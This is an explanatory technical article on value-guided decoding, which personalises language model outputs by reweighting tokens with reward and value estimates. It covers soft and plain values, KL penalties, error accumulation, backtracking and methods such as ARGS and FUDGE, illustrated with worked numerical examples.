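# Value-guided decoding for personalised language model responses

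## How a language model picks words and what it means to suit one person

Value-guided decoding fits a language model's responses to a particular person without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model is a neural network that writes text in small pieces, and decoding is the procedure that chooses each piece. Normally, the choice depends only on the probabilities given by the model writing the response, called the base model. In value-guided decoding, a second model estimates, before the response is finished, how well each possible continuation will suit the person who asked. The decoding procedure uses these estimates to adjust the probabilities for the next piece or to choose which of several partial drafts to keep.

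Guidance at decoding time lets one copy of the base model serve everyone, with only the estimates differing from person to person. The alternative is to train a separate model for each person. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that training is often costly and that most individuals leave too little feedback to learn much from.

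### Tokens, logits and sampling

Language models work with tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 1, an early model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). The model reads a prefix, meaning the prompt together with the part of the response written so far, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The decoding procedure picks one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of single steps, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out:

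$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the response tokens before it.

The probabilities themselves come from raw scores, or logits, one per token. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

$$p(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

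where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The number $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading tokens and a high one spreads it out, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, imagines someone who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One reply is blunt and opens with "You'll be fine". Another is warmer and opens with "That sounds really stressful". If only the tokens "You", "That" and "Practice" could begin the reply, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax at a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, "You" would rise to 87%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so every reply would begin with "You". Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so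 at a temperature of 1 roughly one reply in four would begin with "That". Two common variants shorten the list of tokens before drawing. Top-$k$ sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds $p$.

Adding 1.5 to the logit of "That" and leaving the other logits unchanged raises its probability from 24% to 59% and lowers that of "You" to 36%. The warm reply is now the more likely one, though the model's weights haven't changed. Token-wise guidance makes this kind of adjustment at every step, changing the probability of every next token according to its estimated value. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know how much to adjust each token for a particular person.

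### From choices to a score

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to give one reply a mark out of ten. Reward models exploit this: they are models that learn from such choices to score a finished response for how well it meets some preference. The usual recipe, which Lambert describes in detail, rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

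$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that the judge prefers the first response 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%.

The score typically comes from a language model with a small extra layer that turns the internal state at the last token into a single number. Each training example holds a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, and training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

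A reward model's scores depend heavily on whose choices go into the training data. Standard practice pools annotators' choices, in effect by voting, as *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) describes. Suppose half the annotators always choose the blunt reply to the panicking presenter and half always choose the warm one. The loss is then lowest when the two replies have equal scores, so the reward model learns to score them equally even though every annotator preferred one. Personalised methods avoid this by making the score depend on the person as well. Xie and colleagues write this score as $r(x, y, u)$, where $u$ is the user.

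A personal reward model scores finished responses, so even a perfect one could not directly determine which token a decoder should write next. Suppose the decoder is choosing between "You" and "That" as the first token. "That" might lead to "That sounds really stressful" or "That is nothing to panic about", and how good a start it is depends on which of these the base model would probably go on to write. Guiding the choice of each token therefore requires a value function, which uses the text so far to estimate the reward the finished response will earn (the next section defines it formally). Lambert distinguishes a reward model, used to answer "How good is this whole answer?", from a value function, used to answer "How much reward remains from here?"

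One could instead complete the response after every candidate token and score the results. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a response of 200 tokens, even one trial completion per candidate would require 6.4 million completions for a single reply. Best-of-N sampling is a cruder way to avoid this. It generates $N$ complete responses and returns the one that scores highest, which needs only a reward model but can't correct a draft that has started badly.

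### Keeping close to the base model

Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for what people like, and if a method pursues their scores too hard the text degenerates. Lambert lists the symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, a clutter of special characters. The usual protection is a charge for moving away from the base model, and this requires some way to measure how far a distribution has moved. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, does this. For a new distribution $P$ and an original $Q$,

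$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it grows especially fast when $P$ gives a high probability to something that has a very low probability under $Q$. In the presentation example, raising the logit of "That" by 1.5 produces a divergence of 0.27 (using natural logarithms). Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.25, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one. The expected divergences at each step add up over a whole response, so a modest change at every token can produce a large total divergence in a long reply.

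Training methods and decoding methods both use this quantity. They maximise the expected reward minus $\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\tau$, the KL penalty, sets how heavily to penalise drift from the base model's distribution. A high $\tau$ keeps the text close to what the base model would have written, while a low $\tau$ gives the reward model more influence, so its mistakes affect the text more.

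### What "values" and "preferences" refer to

In "value function", "value" is a reinforcement learning term that means expected reward and has nothing to do with ethics. The terminology can be confusing because papers on personalisation also use "values" and "preferences" for quite different things about a person.

Papers on personalising responses often mean matching a person's preferred style, such as short or long answers, a formal or friendly tone, and numbered lists or paragraphs. Others mean matching the person's priorities among goals. A cautious reader may want warnings and refusals while another wants the fullest possible help, and no single response can fully satisfy both. Still others mean matching moral or political values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that researchers rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly, and that standard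 methods treat all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

Experiments on value-guided decoding mostly test style and priorities, in good part because of the datasets they use. According to the overview by Xie and colleagues, the Personalized Soups data vary responses by expertise, informativeness and friendliness, while other datasets score helpfulness and harmlessness, and one of these also scores humour. Work on moral values tends to use other methods. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) starts from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and adapts models through prompts, changes to internal activations and tuning. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) puts a profile of 60 moral values into the prompt, each with a weight from 0 to 1, and asks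 the model to judge dilemmas using that profile. *Geometry of Values* (2026) sets honesty, justice and autonomy against one another and shifts their priority by editing model weights. A decoding method's success at shortening replies for people who like them short is therefore weak evidence about whether it could respect a person's moral values.

Even simple style preferences can change with the question. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) found this pattern among individual annotators in existing datasets. One annotator preferred a structured recipe with ingredients and steps for a question about lasagne, but chose flowing prose over a numbered list for advice on last-minute cramming. A stored profile that recorded only "likes lists" would have been wrong on the second question.

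### Prompting, tuning and steering

A system that knows a person's preferences can act on them in three broad ways. The simplest is preference prompting, which states the preferences in the prompt and leaves decoding unchanged. It needs no training and works with any model that follows instructions. Xie and colleagues point out that prompt length is limited and that long, complicated profiles require extra computation. They also doubt whether models can reliably follow long statements of what someone values.

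Tuning changes a model's weights. A developer can keep a small set of extra parameters for each user, which requires enough data from each person. Alternatively, the developer can train one model that adapts to a description of the user, which requires training data from varied people and a usable description of each new user.

Steering at decoding time changes how the model chooses text without changing its weights. Token-wise guidance adjusts the choice of each token, while chunk-level search generates several continuations of some tens of tokens each, scores them and keeps the best. Steering allows finer adjustment than a sentence in the prompt does, but it needs extra computation while the user waits, and its results are limited by the quality of the auxiliary model that guides the choice.

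The labels are not always reliable. Yu and colleagues' method is a refined form of preference prompting, although they call it "decoding-time personalization". It selects attributes such as "Concise" or "Empathetic" from a person's past choices, finds the most similar earlier question, and adds that question's attributes to the prompt. It does not change how the model picks the next token.

Researchers steered language models towards fixed attributes, the same for every reader, before they steered them towards individual preferences. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), paired a fixed GPT-2 model with tiny classifiers for attributes such as topic or positive sentiment. At each step they used the classifier's gradients (the directions of change that would raise its score) to shift the base model's internal activations. They also needed a KL term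 to keep the text fluent. Setting the strength of the shift to zero restored the original model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, instead ran a smaller language model twice per step, once conditioned on the wanted attribute and once on its opposite, and used the contrast to reweight every candidate token at once. In their timings, GPT2-XL alone took 0.060 seconds per token, GeDi 0.095 and PPLM 3.116.

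### How studies measure success

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one method's response to another's. Two equally good methods should each win about half. The win rate depends on the opponent, and it doesn't measure how much better the preferred responses are. It also depends on how ties are counted. For example, 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties give a win rate of 50% if a tie counts as zero wins, 60% if it counts as half a win, and 62.5% if ties are excluded.

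The judge is often another language model. It receives instructions, a question and two responses, then picks one response or declares a tie. A widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the responses. Instructions alone have not stopped judges from favouring long answers, which did so well in automated tests that two well-known benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added statistical corrections for length. This is a problem for studies of personalisation because people differ in how long they like responses to be. In such studies the judge usually also receives a description of the person whose taste it should apply, often an invented one. Xie and colleagues describe the result as a simulation of user satisfaction, and it may well reflect a stereotype that the judge and the base model share.

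Where a person's own writing is available, researchers can compare the model's text with it using a family of scores called ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. The scores run from 0 to 1, can be computed without a judge, and are higher when a method reproduces the person's vocabulary and phrasing. They do not measure meaning. If a reviewer wrote "I would not buy this again" and the model produced "I would buy this again", the version of ROUGE-1 that accounts for both missing and extra words would give a score of 0.91.

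## Theory: how a reward becomes a rule for reweighting tokens

Token-wise guidance adds a number to each candidate token's logit. If the goal is to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model, that number has an exact formula. But the formula contains an average over every possible continuation of the response, which is infeasible to compute for a real language model. Much of the theory therefore concerns which approximation to use and how much its errors worsen the results.

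### From whole responses to single tokens

Write $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the base model gives to response $y$, and $\pi$ for the distribution of responses under some method of guidance. The best $\pi$ maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Both terms are averages over responses drawn from $\pi$, so they combine into one:

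$$J(\pi) = -\tau \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}, \qquad J(\pi) = \tau \log Z(x) - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

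The last term is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best choice. Any other $\pi$ falls short of the maximum by exactly $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$.

The solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. At $\tau = 0.25$, one extra point of reward makes a response about 55 times more likely relative to the others. *Drift* (2025), a paper on personalised decoding, starts from this formula and notes that $Z(x)$ is usually intractable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and responses of 200 tokens, $Z(x)$ is a sum of about $10^{901}$ terms.

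Working one token at a time avoids $Z(x)$. Let $s$ be the prefix and $a$ a candidate for the next token. Adding up $\pi^*$ over all the responses that begin with $s$ gives the base model's probability of reaching $s$, times the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the base model's ways of finishing it, divided by $Z(x)$. The logarithm of that average, multiplied by $\tau$, is the soft value of the prefix:

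$$V^*(s) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid s)}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\right]$$

Dividing the total for $s$ followed by $a$ by the total for $s$ cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves the rule for one token:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{V^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}\right)$$

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove an equivalent identity in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, and *PITA* (2025) derives the same rule by backward induction from the last token. Since $V^*(s)$ is the same for every candidate, it cancels in the softmax. The decoder then adds only $V^*(s,a)/\tau$ to the logit of $a$, so the guidance strength $\lambda$ equals $1/\tau$ in the exact solution. In the presentation example, adding 1.5 to the logit of "That" at $\tau = 0.25$ would be correct if "That" were worth 0.375 more reward than either alternative.

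The arbitrary zero point of reward-model scores does not matter here, because a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in $V^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. Their scale does matter, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\tau$. Bradley–Terry training produces smaller score gaps for someone who chooses less consistently, so the same guidance strength would change that person's text less.

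### Soft values and base-model values

Two of the best-known methods use a simpler value. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of a prefix as the plain expected reward if the base model writes the rest:

$$V^{0}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid s)}[r(x,y)]$$

They then choose tokens in proportion to $\pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda V^0(s,a)}$. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at the same formula in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (VAS).

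The soft value gives extra weight to the best continuations, so it is never lower than the plain average reward. The two are equal when every continuation has the same reward, and they move closer together as $\tau$ grows. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, the soft value approaches the reward of the best continuation that the base model could generate.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 under the base model and leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, while token B has probability 0.4 and always leads to a reward of 0.6. Let $\tau = 0.25$, so $\lambda = 4$. The plain values are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, and the rule gives

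$$P(A) = \frac{0.6\, e^{2}}{0.6\, e^{2} + 0.4\, e^{2.4}} \approx 0.50$$

The soft value of B is also 0.6, because its reward is certain. The soft value of A is $0.25 \log\big(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big) \approx 0.83$, and now

$$P(A) = \frac{0.6 \times 27.8}{0.6 \times 27.8 + 0.4 \times 11.0} \approx 0.79$$

One rule lowers the probability of A and the other raises it because they rest on different assumptions about whether the rest of the response is guided. The plain value is the right one if guidance stops after this token, since the base model would then choose the continuation that earns 1 only half the time. If guidance continues, it can steer the text after A towards that continuation, so A is the better opening.

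Suppose a single further token after A decides between the two rewards, and each rule guides that choice as well. At that last step the plain and soft values are both just the reward, so both rules pick the good continuation 98% of the time. The totals are then:

| Value used | Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus τ × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model alone) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
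| Plain base-model value | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Soft value | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The plain value achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement. The disagreement over A disappears once $\tau$ exceeds about 1.2, because drifting is then penalised so heavily that the exact rule favours B too.

At each step, Mudgal and colleagues' rule maximises $\lambda$ times the gain in plain value, minus the KL divergence for that one token. They state this objective explicitly, and their theorem is correct for it. They also remark that it is more restrictive than the objective for whole responses.

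Han and colleagues state in their Proposition 3.1 that the same formula maximises the expected reward of the whole response while keeping its KL divergence below a threshold. Their proof rewrites the reward as a sum of gains at each step, then optimises a single step on its own. But changing one step also changes which prefixes the later, guided steps start from. The example above is a counterexample to the proposition as stated. With the plain value, every positive guidance strength lowers the probability of A, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. The best distribution with a KL divergence of at most 0.56 raises it to 0.79.

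*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to both methods and gives a starker example. One branch always earns 0.1, while the other earns 1 in 5% of the base model's continuations and 0 in the rest. The plain values are 0.1 and 0.05, so under strong guidance the plain rule always takes the first branch and earns 0.1. The exact rule takes the second branch, picks the good continuation and earns 1. The paper adds that the plain rule also drifts further from the base model if the base model rarely takes the first branch. This calculation counts only the divergence from choosing a branch. Picking the good continuation adds $\log 20 \approx 3$ to the exact rule's divergence, so the plain rule drifts further only if the base model takes the first branch less than a twentieth as often as the second.

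They also tested both values on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, Llama 3 8B answered 69.1% correctly without guidance. Guidance with the plain value raised this to 77.8% at a KL divergence of 6.39, and their own method, which estimates the soft value, reached 78.4% at 2.65. On the harder MATH set with Llama 3.1 8B, the plain value gave 45.3% at a divergence of 26.8, and their method gave 46.7% at 8.69. The two methods also train their value functions differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of the formula.

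The gap in drift is still what we would expect from the formulas. When the reward is either 0 or 1, both values rank tokens in the same order but change the odds between them by different amounts. At $\tau = 0.1$, the setting Zhou and colleagues mostly used for their own method, if one token has a 60% chance of leading to a correct answer and another has a 50% chance, the exact rule multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by 1.2, and the plain rule multiplies them by 2.7.

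The plain value remains popular partly because it is easier to estimate. In the two-branch case, 20 sampled completions of the second branch would miss the good continuation 36% of the time, and the soft value depends almost entirely on that continuation when $\tau$ is small. Plain values are also easier to combine when preference weights mix several rewards, because the plain value of the mix is the weighted sum of the individual plain values, which is not true of soft values. *Transfer Q Star* (2024) identifies lack of access to the optimal value as the main obstacle to using the exact rule in practice.

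### Scoring a token by adding it to the prefix

Reinforcement learning usually distinguishes the value of a situation, $V(s)$, from the value of taking an action in it, $Q(s,a)$. A robot that decides to step forward may slip, so $Q(s,a)$ has to average over the situations that could follow. Writing text involves no such uncertainty: adding token $a$ to prefix $s$ always produces the same longer prefix. Hence

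$$Q(s,a) = V(s + a)$$

where $s + a$ is the prefix with the token appended (written $V(s,a)$ above). The same determinism lets the soft value collapse into a single average over complete continuations, as Zhou and colleagues show. With random transitions, it would need a separate calculation at every step.

A network that reads text and outputs one number can therefore score any candidate token appended to the text, so it doesn't need a separate output for each word in the vocabulary. But applying the rule in full requires 32,000 evaluations for every token written.

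Han and colleagues therefore score only the $k$ tokens with the highest probability under the base model, and give every other token the average of those $k$ values. In one comparison they set $k$ to 20. Unscored tokens can still appear, but guidance no longer changes their probabilities relative to one another. With $\tau = 0.25$, the exact rule would raise a token's probability from 0.1% to about 5% if its value were one point above the average and the other tokens all had about average value. The approximation would leave the same token near 0.1% if it were unscored, so it can miss an unusual word that a particular reader would love.

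Considering only the top $k$ tokens can also improve results, because value estimates for rare tokens are often poor. Han and colleagues tried a network that scores the whole vocabulary at once, and found that restricting it to the top $k$ tokens improved results considerably. Performance changed little as $k$ increased to about 2,000, then fell. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still uses the top-$k$ shortcut, even though evaluating more tokens now takes less compute.

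### How small errors accumulate

A response of 200 tokens involves 200 guided choices, and each relies on slightly wrong estimates. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse what happens when the errors stay small at every prefix. They assume that each estimate of the exponentiated value, $W(s) = e^{V^*(s)/\tau}$, lies within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the true $W(s)$.

Their simplest example uses strings made of the letters a, b and c. The base model picks each letter with equal probability, and the only requirement is to avoid c, so ideal guidance would choose a and b equally often. If the estimate is too high by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ whenever the latest letter is a, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each step chooses a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. No estimate is off by more than 10%, but every step favours a.

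Total variation distance measures the result as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this example this distance grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the length, until it levels off. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about 0.26 at 200 letters and 0.71 at 2,000.

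A value function can also fail because its estimates come too late. In the paper's second example, the reward is the share of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and the estimate for each prefix is the correct value of the prefix one token earlier. Every candidate token then receives the same score, so guidance doesn't change the base model's output. The estimate still shows whether the previous token was a mistake, but a decoder that can't go back and change tokens can't use that information.

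If every soft value is within $\epsilon_V$ of the truth, the shortfall in reward minus KL penalty is at most $2H\epsilon_V$, where $H$ is the response length in tokens. For a reward between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 over 200 tokens gives a limit of 4, which is too loose to be reassuring. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the shortfall grows in proportion to length, so a better proof could not remove that dependence in general.

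*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) uses a different measure of error, the Bellman error. It compares the exponentiated value of a prefix with the average over its possible next tokens, which should be equal. If the two always agree within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$, the total variation distance after $t$ tokens is at most $2t\varepsilon$. For 200 tokens, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25%, though guidance may still work above that threshold.

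They also prove that in the worst case any sampling method needs time proportional to at least $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ for $T$ steps. For $T = 200$, ignoring constant factors, this is about 330,000 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but only about 2 when $\varepsilon = 0.005$. The bound grows quickly because Bellman errors compound, so a 10% disagreement at each of 200 steps allows an early value to be wrong by a factor of nearly 200 million.

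Errors do not accumulate in this way if the estimates are consistent, meaning that the Bellman error is zero even though the values are wrong. Such estimates are exact for a slightly different reward, so guidance samples correctly from a slightly different target. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a bound for this case that doesn't grow with the number of steps. Implicit value functions, which come from comparing a tuned model with its untuned reference, are consistent by construction.

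That guarantee holds when the untuned reference is the base model itself and the decoder applies the difference in log-probability at its original strength. *Drift* describes a common arrangement in which the difference is computed from a pair of smaller models and added to a larger model's logits. The estimates are then consistent for the small model but generally not for the large one, so the guarantee no longer applies.

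### Backtracking and parallel drafts

Rohatgi and colleagues address inconsistent estimates by letting the decoder delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, generates text by a random walk among prefixes. Half the time the walk stays where it is, for technical reasons in the proof. Otherwise it deletes the last token, with weight $\hat W(s)$, or adds a token $a$, with weight $\pi_0(a \mid s)\,\hat W(s,a)$, where $\hat W$ is the estimate of $W$. If $\hat W$ is high for a prefix but low for its continuations, the walk will probably delete the last token.

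With these weights, the walk moves from a prefix to each of its extensions as often as it moves back, in the long run. The time it spends at a complete response $y$ is therefore proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \hat W(y)$. If the decoder uses the true reward for complete responses, these proportions match the ideal distribution $\pi^*$ exactly. Errors at intermediate prefixes then affect how quickly the walk converges, but not the distribution it converges to.

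For a fixed error factor, the number of steps in the walk grows roughly as $H^2$. Because the walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, repeated runs bring the total to about $H^3$. A known modification reduces this to $H^2$, which for 200 tokens means 40,000 steps before constant factors, compared with 200 for ordinary decoding. Without the exact final reward, the walk cannot converge to $\pi^*$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for that case, that typical responses under $\pi^*$ keep a reasonable share of their probability.

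One test used strings of balanced brackets, with a small model trained from scratch and an unusual 16-token opening. The model alone completed 2.8% of strings correctly. Token-wise guidance with a learned value function reached 58.0%, and backtracking reached 93.2% but took an average of 393 steps, compared with 17 for token-wise guidance. Drawing eight candidates for each token and keeping the highest-scoring one reached 97.5%, but produced only 18 distinct correct strings, compared with 137 for backtracking. Other tests covered Python test cases and a sentence without the letter "e". All the language tasks were at most 32 tokens long, and none involved a person's preferences.

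Another remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps many drafts at once. After each step, the decoder copies promising drafts and drops weak ones in proportion to their estimated values. Zhu and Lu prove that this approaches the ideal distribution in time that grows polynomially with length, provided the Bellman error is of order $1/T$. The same condition suffices for a method that writes whole responses one after another and accepts or rejects each with a calculated probability. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026), published a month later, describes backtracking as the only approach with provable guarantees so far, but turns to parallel methods because backtracking is inherently sequential. Zhu and Lu's result is an exception to that first claim, though it requires more accurate values than Rohatgi and colleagues' theorem.

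### Whether the reward matches the person

All these results take the reward as given. No proof about decoding can establish that a learned score matches what a particular person wants, and a more exact decoder reproduces the score's mistakes more faithfully. For example, if the reward model scores the blunt and warm replies equally because annotators split evenly between them, the exact rule leaves the base model's odds between the two replies unchanged for every user, so even optimal decoding doesn't help a person who wants warmth.

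Learning the score from the person during use has a different limit. Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, study a decoder that commits to one token at a time and then receives a single noisy rating of the finished text. They show that if ratings of different texts can be unrelated, any algorithm's losses may grow exponentially with the maximum text length, so efficient learning requires an assumption about how people rate texts.

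Their main assumption is that adding the same token to two texts of equal length never widens the gap between their ratings. Under this and other conditions, such as a rating that depends linearly on known features of the text, total losses grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number of conversations. Shin and colleagues report evidence for the assumption in synthetic and real data, but it can fail for ordinary sentences. "You are not" and "You are now" are both unfinished and of little use to the panicking presenter, but adding "ready" to each makes the first alarming and the second reassuring.

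## Two ways to obtain a value function: training one and reading one off a tuned model

Guided decoding needs a value for every candidate token, but reward models learn only from finished responses. Researchers have obtained these values in two ways. One is to train a network to output the value of a prefix, which gives an explicit value function but usually requires a reward model and many scored responses. The other is to compare the probabilities of a model already tuned to the preferences in question with those of its untuned reference, which gives an implicit value function.

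### Scoring unfinished text with an ordinary reward model

The cheapest explicit method trains nothing beyond the reward model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, append each candidate token to the prefix, run an ordinary reward model on the result and add its score to the base model's own:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_0(a \mid s) + w\, r(s + a)$$

The decoder then takes the token with the highest total, or samples in proportion to the exponentiated totals. In the experiments, it scored the 10 most probable tokens at each step, with the weight $w$ set to 1.5. The test used conversations in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Guidance raised the average reward of a Llama 7B model by 19.56% over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the guided reply at least as good in 64.33% of comparisons.

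Both figures make the method look slightly better than it is. The reward model that guided the decoder also scored the results, and the 64.33% includes ties. A percentage change in reward also means little when the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. As the weight $w$ increased, the average reward rose and then fell, and at high weights the replies were less relevant to the prompt. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours tokens that score well immediately, at the expense of the response as a whole.

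A more basic objection is that training a reward model on whole responses does not determine its scores for partial ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss while giving partial responses arbitrary scores. In their example, every partial response scores 0 and only the whole response receives its proper reward. Such a model would rank whole responses perfectly, but a decoder using it would follow the base model unchanged until the last token.

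The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network need not behave that badly. It processes "That sounds really" with the same weights as the complete sentence, so the two scores are probably related, as the gains from ARGS also suggest.

Rashid and colleagues propose training on partial text as well. They cut both responses in a training pair to the same number of tokens and keep the original label. If an annotator preferred "That sounds really stressful" to "You'll be fine", the model also learns to score "That" above "You". Any one of these labels may be misleading, but over many pairs the score should reflect how often annotators prefer responses with one opening to responses with another.

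Contrary to their lemma, score differences can't always reproduce these probabilities exactly, even with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Suppose opening A leads to a reward of 2 or −2 with equal chance, B always leads to 0 and C always leads to 1. A beats B half the time, so A and B need equal scores. But A beats C 39% of the time and B beats C 27% of the time, which requires A and B to have different scores.

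The fix helped a great deal with summarisation. When GPT-2 large summarised Reddit posts, ARGS averaged 1.57 on a separate reward model and the new method averaged 2.36. With greedy decoding, which ARGS used, the new method averaged 2.06. GPT-4 preferred the new method to ARGS in 73% of comparisons. In dialogue with Llama 2 7B, ARGS averaged −0.97 and the new method −0.88, but the standard errors were almost 0.2, so the difference could be noise. Best-of-N sampling with 10 responses averaged 0.17 on the same task.

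### Training on the final outcome

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, had trained a scorer on prefixes several years before ARGS. They wanted text with an attribute $c$ that a finished text either has or lacks, such as formality. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token on the condition that the finished text will have the attribute:

$$P(a \mid s, c) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, P(c \mid s + a)$$

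The base model supplies the first factor and a small classifier estimates the second. Every prefix of a training text becomes a training example with the finished text's label. The classifier therefore learns to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute, even when the prefix shows no sign of it yet.

This is a case of the exact rule, with no plain-value approximation. If the reward is 0 for texts with the attribute and minus infinity for all others, the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the base model's continuations is $P(c \mid s)$ for any $\tau$, so $\log P(c \mid s)$ equals $V^*(s)/\tau$. The equivalence holds only if the classifier is accurate for text the base model would write.

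In one test, Yang and Klein had GPT-2 Medium complete the final couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the line before and end a sentence. They trained a classifier for each requirement on 10 million generated texts, then added the three log-probabilities to the logits. After a line ending in "fear", the decoder produced "That's pretty clear", with "pretty" as filler to put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. The guided lines met all three requirements in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 tuned on the task and none for GPT-2 alone. The automatic check was rather narrow, and Shakespeare's own lines passed it 45% of the time. The guided lines were less fluent by automatic measures.

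Most preferences are matters of degree, so Mudgal and colleagues replace the classifier with a regression. They sample a response $y$ from the base model, score it once, and train the scorer $V_\theta$ to predict that score from every prefix $s_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \big(V_\theta(s_t) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average of the targets. Suppose four sampled replies to the panicking presenter begin with "That". Three continue with "sounds really stressful" and score 0.8, and one continues with "is nothing to panic about" and scores 0.2. The best prediction for "That" is 0.65, the average of the four scores, and the best prediction for "That sounds" is 0.8. With enough samples, the scorer's predictions approach the plain base-model value.

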